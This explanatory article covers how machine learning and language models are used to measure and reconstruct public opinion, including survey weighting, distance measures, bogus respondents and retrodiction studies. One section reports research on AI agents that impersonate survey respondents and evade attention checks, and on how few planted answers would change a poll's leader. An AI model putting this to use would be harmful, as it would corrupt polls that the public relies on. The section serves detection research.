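# Using machine learning to track changing social values and public opinion: methods, tests and failures

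## What tracking public values involves

Tracking public opinion means repeatedly measuring what people in a population say they think. Pollsters and social scientists do this with questionnaires, and some of their series go back to the 1940s. In the 2020s researchers began trying machine learning for part of the job, mostly using large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then answer questions in ordinary language. People write about much of what they believe, and journalists report what polls find, so a model trained on this text can estimate how Americans or Koreans would answer a given question. The estimate may be wrong, or right only for an earlier year, and even a correct estimate doesn't settle what anyone should do with it.

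### Opinions, values and norms

Public opinion is what the members of a population say they think about an issue at a given time, and the share who hold each view. Social values are broader convictions about what is right or important, such as views on religion, family or equality, and they usually change more slowly. A norm is a shared expectation about behavior that group members enforce through approval and disapproval. A man may see nothing wrong with two men holding hands but still not hold another man's hand in his own town, because he expects stares. Norms can outlast the convictions behind them because each person waits for others to break them first, and they can disappear quickly once people notice that hardly anyone still minds. Questionnaires measure opinions and values more easily than norms, because respondents can report their own views better than their neighbors' expectations.

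Presidential approval shows how fast an opinion can change. According to Pew Research Center's *Trump’s Approval Rating Drops as Fewer Americans Are Confident in His Handling* (2026), 47% of Americans approved of Donald Trump's performance in February 2025, 40% in April 2025, 37% in January 2026 and 30% in October 2026. The first seven-point drop took ten weeks. A large event can cause a bigger change within days. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% at the start of September 2001 to 86% by September 20, after the attacks of September 11, according to figures accompanying Pew Research Center's *Trump’s job approval rating is low by historical standards* (2026).

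Attitudes to same-sex relations have taken decades to change. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972. The survey includes a question on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong, with four answers from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". According to Demo Memo (2022), a blog on demographic trends, the share of respondents who chose "always wrong" changed little between 1973 (73%) and 1990 (76%). It then fell to 59% in 2000, 46% in 2010 and 27% in 2021, while the share who chose "not wrong at all" rose from 13% to 61%.

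Values that change slowly can still change unevenly or reverse direction. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, fell to 64% within a year, and was 62% in May 2026. Most of the fall came from Republicans, whose acceptance dropped 21 points in four years. Other countries have had larger reversals. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites several Soviet successor states that turned back toward traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. Extending the last decade's trend in a straight line will miss such reversals.

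### Describing opinion and acting on it

People who talk about AI that "reflects society's values" tend to conflate three tasks: describing what people think now, describing how their views have changed, and deciding what a machine should do. The first two are questions of fact, so a model's answers can be checked against surveys. For example, Gallup's survey supports an estimate that 62% of Americans find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2026, and counts against an estimate of 75%.

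A poll cannot settle what a machine should do. Suppose a developer tied a chatbot's warmth toward gay couples to the level of public acceptance. Acceptance fell nine points between 2022 and 2026. More accurate polling would not help the developer decide whether the chatbot should have cooled by a corresponding amount. To justify following public opinion, the developer would have to argue, on ethical or political grounds, that the majority ought to decide this kind of matter. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early large comparison of language models with American polls, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) wrote that exactly matching the opinions of the US population "may not be desirable". They offered their measurements as a probe of what models do, not as a score for developers to maximize.

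Snapshot accuracy is how closely a model's answers match a population's views at one date. Change accuracy is how closely the change in its answers between two dates matches the change in the population's views. A model can have either without the other. One that gives 62% for every year since 2001 is exactly right for 2026 but 22 points off for 2001, and it shows no change. A model that runs ten points too high in every year is wrong at every date but reproduces the change exactly. Daryani and colleagues call these two measures "snapshot alignment" and "change alignment", and they point out that most tests of whether a model represents a culture correctly have measured only the first.

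### How a repeated survey works

To check either kind of accuracy, researchers need a repeated probability survey, in which pollsters draw respondents at random from the whole population, with known chances of selection. Random selection lets a couple of thousand answers represent a country. With 1,500 people chosen purely at random, a percentage in the sample will fall within about 2.5 points of the true one in 19 samples out of 20. Estimates for small groups are much less precise. Pew Research Center's survey of February 2025 included 148 Hispanic Trump voters, and the margin of error for them was about ten points either way. Pollsters also apply survey weights, numbers that make some respondents count for more than others, so that the sample matches the population.

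Repeated surveys can track change only if they ask the same question each time. Of the GSS respondents who chose one of the four answers in 2022, about 61% picked "not wrong at all". In the same year, 71% told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable. Because the questions differ, the ten-point gap doesn't measure a difference in what Americans believe, and splicing the two series together would show a change that never took place.

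Three surveys supply much of the data in this field, and they run at very different speeds. For the General Social Survey (GSS), NORC has interviewed roughly 3,000 adults from randomly selected US households in even-numbered years since 1994, for about 90 minutes each. Each round repeats a core set of questions. NORC's *America’s Social Mirror* (2025) dates the 2024 fieldwork to April through December, with release in mid-2025. Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology Professor to Add Questions to 2026 General Social Survey* (2026) gives April through November for the 2026 round. The data usually take about six months to come out, so the newest GSS answers available in December 2026 are about two years old.

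The World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981, covers almost 120 societies with a standardized questionnaire. Each round, or wave, takes years. The seventh ran from 2017 to 2022, and the eighth is planned for 2024 to 2026, according to University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. Local teams do the interviewing under local constraints. In South Korea, the seventh wave aimed for 1,200 adults and left out Jeju Island because less than 1% of the population lives there, according to World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. Full random sampling is preferred but may be prohibitively expensive, according to the survey's guidelines in the catalog of IHSN, an international network for household surveys. The British team has a £1 million grant for the 2026 wave, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* from the Policy Institute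 at King's.

Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel measures opinion quickly. *The American Trends Panel* describes about 10,000 adults whom Pew recruits at random, since 2018 from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Panelists answer at most one or two surveys a month, each open for six to twelve days. Because the same people answer repeatedly, Pew can follow a group it defined earlier. In the month after the 2024 election, it recorded how panelists had voted. It could later show that Trump's approval among his own voters had fallen from 95% to 67% without relying on anyone's memory of how they had voted. Regular questioning may make panelists more interested in politics than other people, although Pew finds little sign of serious damage.

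A survey series lasts only while someone pays for it. Axios reported in *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026) that Gallup had decided early that year to stop the poll.

### How a language model comes to hold information about opinion

Most of what a model can reproduce about opinion comes from pretraining, the first stage of building it. The developer runs a very large collection of text through the model and adjusts its billions of internal numbers to better predict the next piece of text. The collection includes poll reports, comment threads, sermons, novels and sociology papers from many years. The model learns statistical associations from this mixture, not from a table of polls organized by date, so news stories from 2005 and 2024 may pull it toward different answers to the same question. People who write a great deal online also influence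 these associations more than people who write little.

Training text also has a cutoff date, after which it includes little or nothing. A model with a cutoff at the end of January 2026 could at best reproduce Trump's approval rating of 37%, but by October the rating was 30%. A year's delay would usually matter less for attitudes to same-sex relations, but a model with a cutoff at the end of 2022 would have missed the seven-point drop in Gallup's series that came just afterwards.

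In post-training, the later stage, examples and ratings from people or other models shape how the model answers, including whether it volunteers an opinion, declines or gives an estimate. This can change the views that appear in a model's answers without adding any information about the public. Santurkar and colleagues note that the internet users who wrote the text, the workers who rated answers and the designers all influence those views. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for one task. For opinion work, the data is usually survey questions paired with the answers of a particular group or year.

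Prompting, by contrast, changes nothing inside the model. A researcher writes a request and collects the output, and the form of the request affects what the output means. Santurkar and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice poll question and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter. In *ChronoCulture*, a test built from survey questions in 72 countries, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) gave models a country, year, question and answer scale and asked them to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option.

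In a 2026 trial, Pew Research Center tested synthetic respondents, which are models prompted or trained to answer a survey as a particular person or kind of person would. Pew gave a model the profile of a real panelist (age, education, religious attendance, past votes and much else, plus 71 variables from an earlier survey). It then asked the model the survey questions one at a time, adding each answer to the prompt before the next question. Pew combined the answers from thousands of these "digital twins" into percentages, using the same survey weights as for the humans.

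### The response distribution and the normalized distance

All these methods can produce a response distribution, the percentage of a population choosing each answer to a survey question. The distribution can show shifts in opinion that don't change the most common answer. When interviewers asked people in Bangladesh about having the army rule the country, "very bad" was the most common answer in both 1996 and 2018. But its share fell from 70.1% to 38.9%, and the share calling army rule fairly or very good rose from 6.8% to 39.0%. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the cases where opinion had shifted.

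To put a number on how far apart two response distributions are, they use what statisticians call the normalized Wasserstein distance, or normalized distance for short. It applies to questions whose answers have an order, such as agree, neither, disagree. Start from one end of the scale and compute cumulative shares, meaning the share of people at or before each option. Take the absolute difference between the two distributions' cumulative shares at each option, add these up, and divide by the number of options minus one. For $K$ evenly spaced options,

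$$W(p,q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j)-F_q(j)\right|,$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the cumulative share of distribution $p$ at option $j$. The result lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (everyone at one end in one distribution, everyone at the other end in the other).

In an invented example, 50% of a population agree with a statement in one year, 30% are neutral and 20% disagree. Ten years later, 30% agree, 30% are neutral and 40% disagree.

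| | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Later share | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Earlier cumulative share | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Later cumulative share | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Absolute difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The distance is (0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20. That matches intuition: the change is what you would get if a fifth of the population crossed the whole scale. The order of the answers matters here. If everyone in a poll answers "a great deal", a prediction of "a fair amount" is a near miss and a prediction of "not at all" is a complete one. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because some common alternatives would score the two mistakes alike. (They report one minus the distance, averaged over questions, so that higher is better.)

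Real changes of 0.20 or more are rare. Saha and colleagues compared answers to the same question in the same country at two dates, and only 390 of their 10,360 comparisons reached that level. They count changes of up to 0.03 as stable. For the GSS question on same-sex relations (variable *homosex*), the formula gives a change of 0.01 from 1973 to 1990 and 0.48 from 1990 to 2022, using the raw yearly counts.

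The measure does not show the direction of change. If a population goes from 20/60/20 to 40/20/40, it has split toward both ends, but the distance is 0.20, the same as for the one-way shift in the table. Researchers who want to know where opinion went, and not just how far, therefore need to look at the shares as well. The formula can be applied to two polls to measure the public's change, to a model's estimate and a poll to measure the model's error, or to a model's estimates for two years to measure the change that the model predicts.

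### Who wants such systems, and the order of the work

Pollsters are interested in machine learning because fieldwork is slow and expensive. Campaigns would like to try a message on a simulated electorate before paying to test it on a real one. Social scientists hope for cheap substitutes for human samples, and for estimates covering years in which nobody asked the question. Synthetic surveys can also be expensive, however. Pew Research Center cut one of its own from 8,512 respondents to 6,700 because of the cost of running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. Developers want models that respect the current values of the people who use them. In their case, describing opinion leads most easily to acting on it, because the same model that estimates what people think also talks to them.

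People who build a tracking system first choose data and find out who is missing from it. They then train a model, for instance to reconstruct the answers the public would have given in years without a survey. They test its predictions against a new poll and check separately whether the predictions move when the public moves. After that they have to keep the system up to date, find out whose values the suppliers of text and ratings have put into it, and watch for whether its published estimates change the opinions it measures. Deciding what the results may be used for comes last, though it is better to think about this earlier. Mistakes made near the start are hard to catch later. If a group is missing from both the training data and the poll used as the test, the model can pass the test and still be wrong about that group.

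## Choosing the data and seeing who is missing from it

A tracking system can learn from polls, news, social media and published research, all of which leave people out. Polls need the closest look, partly because researchers also use them to test everything else, and partly because pollsters know how many people they tried and failed to reach, while a collection of social media posts has no record of the people who never post.

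### Polls: coverage, non-response and weights

A poll measures how people answer when asked a fixed question. It can detect a change within days, as Pew's panel does, or after about two years, as the GSS does. Polls miss people in two ways. Some people have no chance of being selected, which pollsters call a coverage problem. For example, NORC draws the GSS sample from ordinary housing, which excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. Others are invited but don't answer, and pollsters usually adjust for this non-response with survey weights.

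Suppose graduates make up 40% of a population but 60% of the people who answer a poll on some policy.

| | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Support among those who answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 70% |
| Others | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 40% |

The raw figure for support is 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 40 = 58%. To correct it, the pollster weights each answer by the respondent's group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The estimate becomes 0.40 × 70 + 0.60 × 40 = 52%.

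This works only if the non-graduates who answered resemble the ones who didn't. Suppose half of all non-graduates never answer polls, and support among that half is 30%. Support among all non-graduates is then 35%, and true support in the population is 0.40 × 70 + 0.60 × 35 = 49%. The pollster still gets 52%, and can't detect the three-point error from the data because the people who never answer aren't in it. A sample ten times as large would give 52% again, with a smaller margin of error.

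### False trends

A constant error does little harm to a system that tracks change, but an error that varies over time can create a false trend. Suppose nobody in the example changes their mind, but graduates make up 40% of the sample in one year and 60% in the next. Raw support rises from 52% to 58%, and weighting by education removes this false increase. But if everyone answers in the first year and the reluctant half of the non-graduates drop out before the second, the estimate rises from 49% to 52% even after weighting by education.

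Something like this happened to the GSS in 2021. NORC had relied on face-to-face interviews since 1972, but during the pandemic it mailed people invitations to a web questionnaire, with the telephone as a fallback. The response rate was 17.4%, compared with "well above 50 percent" in the past, according to NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021). Black respondents fell from 16.4% of the unweighted sample in 2018 to 12.3%. Interviewers had always been able to record "don't know", but the web version didn't offer that option on opinion questions. NORC weighted the sample to census figures for education, sex, age, region, race and ethnicity. It also asks anyone reporting the results to warn readers that a change seen in 2021 may come from the new method. In 2022 NORC mixed face-to-face, web and phone interviews, and it extended the warning to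 that round.

Religion isn't on that list of traits. Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024), in *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious*, compared the new sample with a GSS panel in which NORC reinterviewed earlier respondents. They concluded that the web survey had lost many of the most religious Americans, and that the switch to the web had caused the apparent collapse of intense religion in 2021.

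The same error can affect answers about same-sex relations. Religious people more often call such relations wrong, so a sample with too few of them will overstate acceptance. Part of the fall in "always wrong" answers between 2010 and 2021 may reflect who answered, though Gallup's separate series moved the same way, so the direction is not in doubt. A model trained on the raw GSS series will reproduce a sudden turn in 2021, and a developer who tests it against the same series will count that error as a correct prediction.

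Changing the question can distort a trend as much as changing the sample. Hackett and Conrad (2026), in *Changing survey measures and measuring change*, collected examples from the measurement of religion. Australia's census moved "no religion" from last in the list of answers in 2011 to first in 2016, and the share choosing it rose from 24% to 33%. An international survey that kept its question the same found a rise of only about three points. Slovakia's census replaced one question about people's religion with two, the first asking whether they had one at all. The share without a religion rose from 15% in 2011 to 25% in 2021, but the European Social Survey, which used the two-question form, had already found 25% in 2012. Such changes can also hide or reverse a trend. Lithuania switched from two questions to one, and its share without a religion fell from 10% to 7%. Hackett and Conrad don't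 dispute that the group is growing in many countries, but they think the measurements may have exaggerated how fast.

Sometimes a survey leaves out a whole question in a country. In the World Values Survey, these omissions cluster in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, where questions about the government or sexuality may be risky to ask. A model has the least data to learn from in those countries, and nobody can check its estimates for them. A world average that leaves them out describes only the countries where people could be asked.

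### Bogus and machine-written answers

Weighting also depends on respondents being who they claim to be. Anyone can sign up for an online opt-in poll, take as many surveys as they like and collect a small reward for each. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports on a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents, conducted just after the 2024 election, that included four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one of the four, and a commercial screening service flagged nearly half the sample.

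Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look for those groups and offer them more surveys. In an earlier Pew Research Center comparison, errors in opt-in samples were on average nearly twice as large for these two groups as for the general population. Random samples contain few people from small groups, but it is risky for a tracking system to fill that gap with a cheap opt-in file of thousands of self-described Hispanic respondents.

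Removing bogus respondents can make a poll's result less accurate. Before any screening, the opt-in poll had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, when Trump had actually won by 50% to 48%. Harris led by three points once the people who failed the trap questions were removed, and by six with the commercial screening. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, and the bogus ones had partly hidden this because they tended to say they had voted for Trump. A developer who chose the file that best matched the election result would therefore have chosen the one with the most bogus respondents.

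Pollsters sometimes also screen respondents by keeping only those whose name and address match an official voter record. This backfired when Pew Research Center tried it. The share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of careless clicking, rose from 7% to 12%. The screen had removed the people who declined to give a name and address, who made up about half the sample and were mostly genuine.

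In that survey, from November 2024, Pew classed about 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, though it may have missed subtler ones. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person, keeps its answers consistent and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 planted answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

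Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a commercial panel, where companies check identities, devices and behavior over time. (One of the five works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.) They have a point, but Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI agents on commercial platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to samples from seven platforms, and selected five tests that AI agents often failed and people rarely did. At least one test was failed by 2.4% of people in person, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the lowest and highest online rates. Some of those who failed may have been humans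 who pasted in text, so these are not exact counts of agents, but the differences between platforms are large enough to matter.

One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that they never detected. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete, for a reward of $1, which Zhang and colleagues find reassuring. That loss should discourage people who fake answers for money, but it may not deter someone who wants to move a poll, since 52 fake answers would cost only about $324. The agents would still have to get onto the panel and into the sample. Polls that draw their samples from lists of addresses are probably immune, as Westwood himself notes, because nobody can volunteer for them. Where machine-written answers do get into a survey, a model trained on it learns partly from the output of other models.

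### News and social media

News coverage responds to events within hours, but it measures what journalists and editors thought worth covering, and it can increase sharply while opinion stays the same. American newspapers wrote far more about gay men during the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s than they had in 1973, but the share of GSS respondents who called same-sex relations "always wrong" hardly changed between 1973 and 1990. Anyone inferring opinion from the number of articles would have wrongly concluded that it had changed greatly. News also leaves out people whom no reporter quotes, and there is no response rate to show how many they are.

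News coverage still contains some information about public opinion, and researchers have trained models on it that predict poll answers. This may be partly because journalists report polls, but then they also pass on the polls' errors. Hackett and Conrad point out that when CNN reported that Australians without a religion outnumbered Catholics for the first time, it didn't mention that the list of answers had been reordered. In Britain, a YouGov poll for the Bible Society found that churchgoing among 18- to 34-year-olds had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024, according to Premier Christian News. YouGov recruits its respondents from an opt-in panel. In the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample, churchgoing Christians fell from 8% to 6% of that age group, OSV News reports. The Bible Society and YouGov defended their figures, but Pew Research Center found no clear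 evidence of a revival in random samples. A revival makes a better story than no change, so a model trained on news will probably reflect the claimed revival more than the evidence against it.

Social media is faster still, and people give their opinions there without being asked, but most people offer none. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, cite a 24-hour count of Twitter in which about 8 million American accounts posted, roughly one for every 30 adults. About 5% of the material was political, judging by the hashtags. People who post about politics care about it more than most, and which platform they use often depends on their politics.

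Cerina and Duch nevertheless tried to turn such accounts into a poll of the 2020 US presidential election. They collected accounts that had posted about Trump or Biden in the run-up to the vote. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo each user's self-description, stated location and recent posts, and had it fill in a survey form for that person covering age, sex, education, income, past vote and current vote. This produced data in the form of an ordinary survey, but with a badly skewed sample, which they adjusted using multilevel regression and post-stratification. In this method, a statistical model first estimates how the vote varies with characteristics such as age, education and state. The researcher then applies the model to every combination of those characteristics in the population and weights each result by the number of people with that combination.

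This is a more elaborate kind of weighting, and on its own it depends on the same weak assumption that, within each combination, people who post are like people who don't. That assumption fails badly here because a person's vote affects whether they post about the candidates at all. Cerina and Duch therefore added a term to the regression that corrects for selection on the vote itself. The strength of that selection can't be estimated from the sample alone, so any such correction depends on outside information or assumptions. They report that their state-level estimates were about as accurate as those of FiveThirtyEight, which combined many polls.

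The labels look less reliable than that result suggests. Nobody knew the account holders' real incomes, so Cerina and Duch compared the model's labels with those of paid human workers, and found only moderate agreement. In a sample of 1,000 people, replacing a human labeler with the model would have put 590 more of them in the income bracket above $100,000 and 183 more among the college-educated. The workers thought 354 of the accounts belonged to people who would not vote in 2020, and the model put 366 in that category, but only 71 accounts were on both lists. The workers may have been wrong too.

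An election is also about the easiest target for this method. Huge numbers of people post about it, nearly all the votes go to two candidates, and officials publish the result in every state. People write far less about their views on divorce or prayer, and there is no official count of those views to check an estimate against.

### Published research

Academic studies give a model evidence, mostly missing from the other sources, about how attitudes relate to each other and what changes them. But they can take a long time to appear. Pew fielded its survey on bogus respondents in November 2024 and published the results in August 2026, and Cerina and Duch's account of the 2020 election dates from December 2025. Researchers often study the people they can recruit most easily, commonly students, and most samples come from Western countries. Studies that recruit on the online platforms also collect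 those platforms' bogus answers. A published finding about a few hundred undergraduates may then enter the training text as a finding about people in general.

Models work less well in countries that are missing from their data. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which language models simulated German and other non-American respondents less well than American ones.

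### Can training repair a skewed sample?

A language model's training text includes writing by and about many people missing from any given survey, so a model further trained on a skewed sample might still predict the answers of people outside it. Holtdirk and colleagues tested this with interviews from the German Longitudinal Election Study after the 2017 federal election. They held back a random 20% of respondents and tried to predict how those people had voted. For training they used either all the remaining respondents or, to skew the sample deliberately, only one group: students (6% of all respondents), residents of the eastern state of Thuringia (5%), or unemployed people (2%). They fine-tuned small Llama models, which anyone can download, and compared them with standard statistical classifiers and with GPT-4o, a much larger model that they prompted without further training.

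To compare vote shares, they used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true shares. The normalized distance doesn't suit parties because they have no natural order. A total variation distance of 0.30 means that 30% of the votes are assigned to the wrong party. When trained on students alone, logistic regression, one of the standard classifiers, scored about 0.30, and the two larger fine-tuned models came considerably closer to the true result. When trained on data from Thuringia, however, the fine-tuned models predicted vote shares no better than the classifiers. Both gave the Christian Democrats too much and the Greens too little, just as the Thuringian sample did. When trained only on the unemployed, the fine-tuned models did no better than the models without fine-tuning, and GPT-4o was narrowly the best. When trained on the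 full random sample, the fine-tuned models and the classifiers did about equally well.

So the repair clearly worked on vote shares for only one of the three skewed samples, and even there it depended on knowing which party each person identified with. When the researchers withheld that information, the predictions of the model trained on students shifted toward student politics, with too many left-wing votes and too many non-voters. The model fills the gaps in its training sample with information from pretraining, which is a second sample with its own missing people and its own date. The 2017 result is also widely available online. Holtdirk and colleagues doubt that the models had simply memorized it, because without fine-tuning the models got the vote shares badly wrong, but the researchers can't rule out that it helped somewhat. The test respondents also came from the same survey as the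 training respondents, so Germans who never answer the election study were absent from both.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, ask less of the machine. Their method needs a survey of $n$ people and a much larger file, such as census data, which lists characteristics but no opinions. A model predicts everyone's answer ($f$) from their characteristics, and the real answers ($Y$) from the survey correct it. In the simplest case the estimate is

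$$\bar{f}_{\text{file}}+\left(\bar{Y}_{\text{survey}}-\bar{f}_{\text{survey}}\right).$$

A bar marks an average, so the first term is the average prediction over the large file. The second, in brackets, is the average error among people who answered. If the model's predictions average five points too high, the second term removes those five points. A model that explains a fraction $R^2$ of the variation in answers makes a survey of $n$ people about as precise as one of $n/(1-R^2)$, so an $R^2$ of 0.10 has the same effect as 11% more interviews. Across 83 questions from the GSS and a national health survey, Wei and Zhu found gains of 7 to 12% with models trained on survey data and smaller gains with language models.

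They say explicitly that the method does not make a sample representative. In the example of the graduates, it would give the pollster 52% with a narrower margin of error, but the true figure would still be 49%. The correction is based on the people who answer, so it can't account for the people who don't.

### Checks to make before training

A developer can find many of these problems with a spreadsheet that starts with the history of each series. For every year, it lists who could be selected, what share answered, how the interviews took place, and the exact wording and order of the answers. A change in any of these may create a false trend. If the survey organization tried the old and new versions on random halves of its sample, the difference between the halves' results measures the effect of the change. If it didn't, Hackett and Conrad suggest comparing the series with another good survey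 that kept its method constant over the same years.

Developers should also check the makeup of the sample year by year. Before weighting, they should compare it with the census and, where a trustworthy benchmark exists, check traits the pollster doesn't weight on, such as churchgoing. They can then weight each year to that year's census and see whether the trend shrinks. They shouldn't weight every year to the same mix, because a country's share of graduates can really grow, and their views are then part of the change.

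With opt-in data, the supplier should be able to say how it recruited people and what share failed trap questions, with separate figures for young people and minorities. A close match to a known result doesn't prove that the data are free of bad responses. For international surveys, a table of questions by country and year will show the gaps, which should stay marked as missing so that nobody mistakes a guess for an observation. Every news item needs a source and date, and the developer should merge repeated stories about the same poll, since otherwise one bad poll may be counted many times.

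Researchers also have to choose the test poll at this stage, and it should come from a survey that recruits people differently from the training surveys. Two polls that miss the same half of the non-graduates will both come out at 52%, and their agreement will make the wrong figure look correct.

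## Training a model to reconstruct opinion trends

Even well-run surveys have gaps that weighting can't fill. NORC has included thousands of questions in the GSS since 1972, but it asked most of them in only one or two years, often after an issue had become prominent, so the survey tends to miss the start of a change in opinion. Retrodiction estimates how people would have answered a question in the years when it wasn't asked. It has produced the strongest evidence so far that machine learning can track opinion over time, although a much simpler method does surprisingly well on the same test.

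### Three ways to predict survey answers

The earliest method relies on prompting alone. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in 2019. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Each description gave the person's race, sex, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other traits, and ended with "In 2016, I voted for" or the equivalent for 2012 or 2020. They then recorded which candidate's name GPT-3 assigned a higher probability of coming next.

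The descriptions came from a survey to correct for who writes online. If $b$ stands for a description, the estimated vote is

$$P(\text{vote})=\sum_b P_{\text{GPT-3}}(\text{vote}\mid b)\,P_{\text{survey}}(b).$$

The survey supplies the right mix of people, so GPT-3 only has to predict how each kind of person votes. Its predictions matched the reported votes of 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. Many of these votes are easy to predict once the description includes a party. The match was 97% for strong partisans in every year, but in 2020 it was 53% for independents who leaned toward neither party, barely better than chance.

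The averages, however, got the direction of change wrong. GPT-3's estimate of the Republican share of the two-party vote rose from 43.2% in 2016 to 47.2% in 2020, while the share among the survey's respondents fell from 47.7% to 41.2%. Each estimate was within about six points of the survey, but the first was too low and the second too high. The 2020 descriptions also lacked two of the traits used earlier. Differences between groups may be easier to predict than changes over time. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), Kozlowski and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 reproduced partisan differences over COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases, even though its training text ended before the pandemic.

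Fine-tuning a model on survey results gives more accurate percentages. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the response distribution for each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or college graduates. The model receives a group and a question and assigns a probability to each answer letter. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares $p$ and the predicted shares $\hat p$:

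$$D=\sum_j p(j)\,\log\frac{p(j)}{\hat p(j)}.$$

This measure heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to a common answer. If 60% of a group choose an answer and the model gives it 10%, that answer adds 0.6 × ln 6, or about 1.08, to the total.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the GSS. Without fine-tuning, the small model Llama-2-7B had an average normalized distance of 0.173 from the real answers to the Pew questions, compared with 0.178 for giving every answer the same share. Fine-tuning cut the distance to 0.106 on the Pew questions and from 0.206 to 0.121 on the GSS questions. Both remained well above the floor of about 0.03 that comes from chance differences between samples of respondents. Fine-tuning also improved predictions for groups absent from the training data. For age groups, which the data did not include, it closed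 about 45% of the gap between the original score and the floor, almost the same as for groups in the data.

More surveys would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data gave roughly three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that reaching a distance of 0.07 would take 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions. A distance of 0.1 is large compared with most real changes in opinion, which rarely reach 0.2 even over decades. The model might still have good change accuracy, but they didn't test this and list change over time among the open problems.

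The third method trains the model on dated news. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, a small model that had learned to fill in missing words from Wikipedia and books. They trained separate copies, each on a week of coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They then had each copy fill in the missing word in sentences such as one calling the outbreak a "major" or "minor" threat to Americans' health. To score each word, they added up the probabilities of the word and its synonyms and divided the sum by the original BERT's probability for the word. They compared the scores with Pew surveys of people who named that outlet as their main source of news.

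The correlation between scores and survey answers was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. The scores were far from precise, explaining only about 27% of the variation in the answers, but the predictions did change with events. The versions trained on the New York Times predicted that about 45% of its readers considered the virus a minor threat in late January 2020 and about 25% a few months later, in line with surveys from that period.

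The method worked much less well for consumer confidence, where the correlation over 24 months was only 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the country's economy had been doing, but −0.27 for questions about respondents' own past circumstances. People can learn about the national economy from the news, but they know from their own experience whether they are better off than last year. Chu and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, and it suggests that a model trained on news can follow only opinions that people get partly from the news.

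### How Kim and Lee's model works

Unlike these studies, *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) follows opinion on issues across decades, using the GSS. The latest version covers 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions in 33 waves from 1972 to 2021. Kim and Lee reduced every question to two outcomes, so that "strongly agree" and "agree" count as 1, and "neither", "disagree" and "strongly disagree" count as 0. The model can therefore estimate the share of people who agree, but not the share who would choose each answer.

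The model represents each question, respondent and survey year as an embedding, a list of numbers (here 50) that places similar items close together.

To create the question embedding, Kim and Lee run the question's wording through Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They use the 4,096 numbers that make up its internal state at the end of the question, rather than its answer. A small trainable layer compresses these to 50 numbers, while Alpaca itself stays unchanged. Questions with similar meanings start out with similar numbers, so answers to one question can help predict answers to another.

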